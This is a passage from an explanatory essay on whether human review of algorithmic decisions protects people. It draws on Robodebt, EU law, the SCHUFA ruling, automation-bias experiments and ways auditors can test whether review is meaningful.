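Requiring a human decision can harm the people it is meant to protect. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, intended for places such as poor rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert had to confirm each diagnosis, the software could not be used where it is needed, and some patients would learn too late that they had cancer.

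The same can be true where human experts are available but make more mistakes than a system would. Suppose 10,000 people who qualify for a benefit apply each year, and officials would wrongly reject 8% of them while a system would wrongly reject 3%. Keeping the decision in human hands would deprive another 500 people of the benefit each year. The people who insist on human decisions are seldom the ones who lose benefits this way, and it would be hard to persuade those 500 that the decision to rely on officials showed them respect.

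This is a strong argument, but it depends on the 3% being an accurate measure of wrongful rejections. The hospital software that predicted costs looked accurate because its developers had measured the wrong thing. A software fault can also harm many more people than a careless official, whose mistakes affect only one caseload. By late 2016, Robodebt was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. A government that delegates decisions to software therefore needs a way to notice a fault quickly and stop the system.

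With those precautions, people can delegate decisions to the system and remain responsible for them. The government would still have to answer for choosing to use the system and for the 300 eligible people the system rejected each year.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt?

People who reviewed individual cases could not stop Robodebt's income averaging. In March 2017, a tribunal decided in one appeal that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not challenge the decision but kept averaging other people's incomes. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected the method. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on such a systemic failure.

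Adding a person to the process did not stop it either. From 2017 the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years it still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts. Sun described the Royal Commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but a human who applied the same rule would produce the same unlawful debt. Jamal's proposal for a responsible human reviewer for every algorithmic recommendation has the same weakness. Reviewing 20,000 notices a week at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or more than 260 full-time staff, and they could all check the arithmetic correctly and still approve unlawful debts.

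Several people had the power to stop the whole scheme or force a proper review of it. The table gives the Royal Commission's view of what they knew, as the Attorney-General's Department summarises it, and what they could have done.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials at Social Services, 2015 | Their own lawyers had warned that averaged debts might be unlawful | Asked how the scheme would work without averaging |
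| Minister for Social Services, 2015 | An earlier brief had told him the scheme needed a change in the law | Asked why the final proposal contradicted this |
| Head of Human Services, 2017 | Her stand-in had requested legal advice on averaging | Let the lawyers finish it |
| Chief lawyer at Human Services, 2017 | The tribunal had found averaging unlawful | Recommended independent legal advice |
| Minister for Human Services, 2017 | Two families had named the scheme as a factor in a relative's suicide | Ordered a comprehensive review |

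The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it along with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman accepted the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. An auditor who relied on the same assurance could have made the same mistake.

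Holding people to account afterwards proved difficult. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions they had made could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including the former head of Human Services and the 2015 minister, of corrupt conduct, but did not decide whether they had done their jobs well.

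Being responsible for Robodebt would have meant settling the legal question before launch, taking the 95% figure seriously, and looking at the results of a 2015 trial in which about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort", but the department used it when people failed to supply evidence, so anyone who knew the trial results should have expected it to be common. Officials decided not to send the head of the department a written brief on those results. Once the scheme was running, the person responsible would have had to treat each tribunal defeat as a warning about every similar debt, and to stop the scheme until someone resolved the problem.

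Such a person also needs information from people who handle individual cases. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed that the process could not gather the information staff needed to calculate a debt properly. She had no authority to change it, so she told her supervisor and then her directors in 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

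## Does human review catch what audits miss?

Human reviewers can catch mistakes an audit misses, but experiments show that they often fail to. An auditor mostly studies a system's overall record, while a reviewer sees one person's file and might notice, for example, that the software has confused two people with the same name. European law relies heavily on such reviewers. How much they help depends on their time, information and power, and on whether anyone finds out later if they were right.

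### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

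The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both requirements were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also softened a more general duty, so that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

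Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Green (2021) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends.

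### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice made this tactic riskier in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A woman known as OQ brought a case after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

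Verfassungsblog (2023) explains the court's two main reasons for counting the score as a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Also, if the score had not counted as a decision, applicants would have lost legal protections, including the right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

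Under New York's hiring law, the employer says how much weight it gives a score. In the SCHUFA case, the court looked at what happened to people with low scores. An auditor can do the same by comparing scores with final decisions, but the ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Few cited evidence that oversight works, and Green concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

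Some reviewers accept bad advice. Police officers in London who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Other reviewers override good advice when it conflicts with their existing preferences. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Outcomes for the two groups could therefore be unequal even if the tool gave them equal scores.

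Experiments that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019 helped establish this concern. The researchers asked people online to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a risk score. The scores could make predictions more accurate, but participants were poor at judging when to depart from them. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), participants who saw a risk score were also more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that risk scores led people making simulated pre-trial decisions to give more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, without realising it.

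These early experiments may exaggerate how often professionals accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, which included all four studies that found no automation bias.

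But many real reviewers are in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An employee with a long queue of cases may behave more like these participants than like an expert in a careful study.

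### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

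The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more sceptical than the people using the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, only the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

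Participants did not follow either AI closely. When the AI rated one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The results also show that a reviewer can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias.

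The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI gave them no new way to discriminate but did not stop them from discriminating. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation.

Participants in the experiment had only a few euros at stake and saw six characteristics of each applicant, while real recruiters know more. Even so, the experiment casts doubt on how much Article 14 can achieve by making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that providers must enable this awareness, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the context in which people use it. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot give a bank's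 employees more time to read files.

### Can better design help?

Researchers have tried changing what reviewers see. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. In the studies Green reviewed, by contrast, explanations often increased trust in wrong advice. However, the parole experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, even though agreement is a mistake only when the AI is wrong.

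Another option is for the software to give no advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but led them to miss more cases. A hospital would have to decide whether that reduction is worth the additional missed cases, because a missed illness may matter much more than an unnecessary test.

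Field trials can show what happens when reviewers' decisions have real consequences. In the child protection trial described in *Better Together?* (2025), workers saw an algorithm's risk score for some referrals and not for others. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but the trial measured harm to children, so the researchers could check whether the tool helped children, not just whether workers agreed with it. They found that the tool reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low risk scores.

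### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who cannot prevent a mistake may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when water was actually draining away through a jammed valve. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level the operators needed to know, and the readings they relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident. Newspapers still blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the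 accident worse, but argues that blaming them leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Although the detective should have checked the match, the chief and the vendors had more control over whether detectives received such matches.

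Article 14 could create more crumple zones if organisations treat a named overseer as proof that someone was in control. A benefits officer with a "stop" button is a convenient person to blame, even if her manager would have disciplined her for pressing it.

### Why breast screening is different

Combining radiologists with AI worked well in a Swedish trial of breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them look for cancer.

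| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row can be calculated from the first two. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, or 80.5%. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44.2%.

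The difference in later diagnoses could be due to chance. A screening programme can also raise its detection rate by finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. But most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit. The trial compared whole procedures, so it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

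Researchers could make this comparison because doctors can find missed cancers later. If a radiologist clears a woman who has a growing tumour, another doctor may diagnose it a year later. That diagnosis does not depend on the radiologist's judgement, so hospitals can use it to find out which procedure misses more cancers.

No later event shows whether a welfare investigation was justified. The suspicion may have been reasonable even if a home visit finds nothing, and a visit that uncovers a small undeclared income may still have been too intrusive for the sum involved. If a caseworker dismisses a flag, usually nobody looks further. A city could investigate some people at random to estimate how much fraud its caseworkers miss, but it would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies a home visit.

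### How to audit human review

An auditor can at least find out whether decisions get meaningful human review, though organisations often have little evidence of it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who is supposed to review decisions but not whether they are able to.

Suppose four employees at a benefits office review 600 software flags a week. If each has 30 hours a week for this work, they have an average of 12 minutes per flag. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, they can properly review only 360 flags, so an auditor knows without watching anyone work that they are skimming or skipping at least 240.

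| What real review needs | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| Time | Compare the hours available with the time a careful review takes |
| Information independent of the score | Give reviewers the same test file with a high or a low score, and see whether their decisions change |
| Authority to refuse | Follow 20 overrides to see whether they took effect or a manager reversed them |
| Protection for people who refuse | Interview reviewers confidentially, and check whether those who override more get worse appraisals |
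| Records of overrides | Check the reasons given, and compare override rates between groups |

The second test also suggests a remedy. Green cites evidence that people use advice better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. The office could hide the score until the reviewer has read the bank statements and recorded a preliminary decision.

Some agencies require reviewers to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval each time they override the system. The resulting records help auditors, but the requirement also makes disagreeing with the system harder than agreeing, and people correct fewer mistakes when corrections take effort. Agencies could ask for an equally short reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the system's output.

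The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But if two offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, one may have corrected every error and the other none.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden | 80 | 10 |
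| Correct flags overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Mistakes left after review | 20 + 20 = 40 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

Both offices have an override rate of 10%. Without review, each would have made 100 mistakes, so reviewers prevent 60 mistakes in office A and add 80 in office B.

An auditor has to know which flags are wrong to tell the offices apart. She could plant errors in dummy cases, such as another person's bank statement in the file, and count how many the reviewers notice, but this works only for errors with a clear answer. She could also ask a second group to judge, without seeing the score, whether a suspicion justified a home visit. This would only measure whether the groups agree, and both might be too suspicious, as Amsterdam's caseworkers may have been.

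HIIG, the institute behind the Impact-AI method, concludes from a study of credit lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. An auditor is least likely to know the correct answer in those cases, so these tests also miss part of what human judgement is for.

### Should institutions be overseen instead?

Green proposes that governments stop relying on oversight of individual decisions as their main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would test the tool with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance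 technology.

Some uses would be banned. For the rest, people's role would depend on how much the agency can trust the algorithm and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |

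The Swedish trial is close to the kind of evidence Green wants, because it tested radiologists and AI together. The Joint Research Centre reached a view similar to Green's after its own experiment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends an integrated system of oversight that includes regular monitoring of results and gives decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

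Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system and could catch faults that no caseworker has the power to fix, such as Robodebt's unlawful averaging. But institutions can fail too, as Australia's Ombudsman did over Robodebt. A busy city council might approve a long technical report that nobody has read. Staff may also behave differently in a trial than they do two years later with twice as many cases, so Green would require agencies to keep monitoring them.

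Institutional approval also would not help someone whose file contains another person's debts. She needs an employee who can correct it that day, and Green does not propose removing such employees. The institution can then learn from these corrections. If reviewers reject a third of all flags because the software keeps confusing people who share a surname, the agency should repair the software or stop using it, even if the reviewers catch every mistake.
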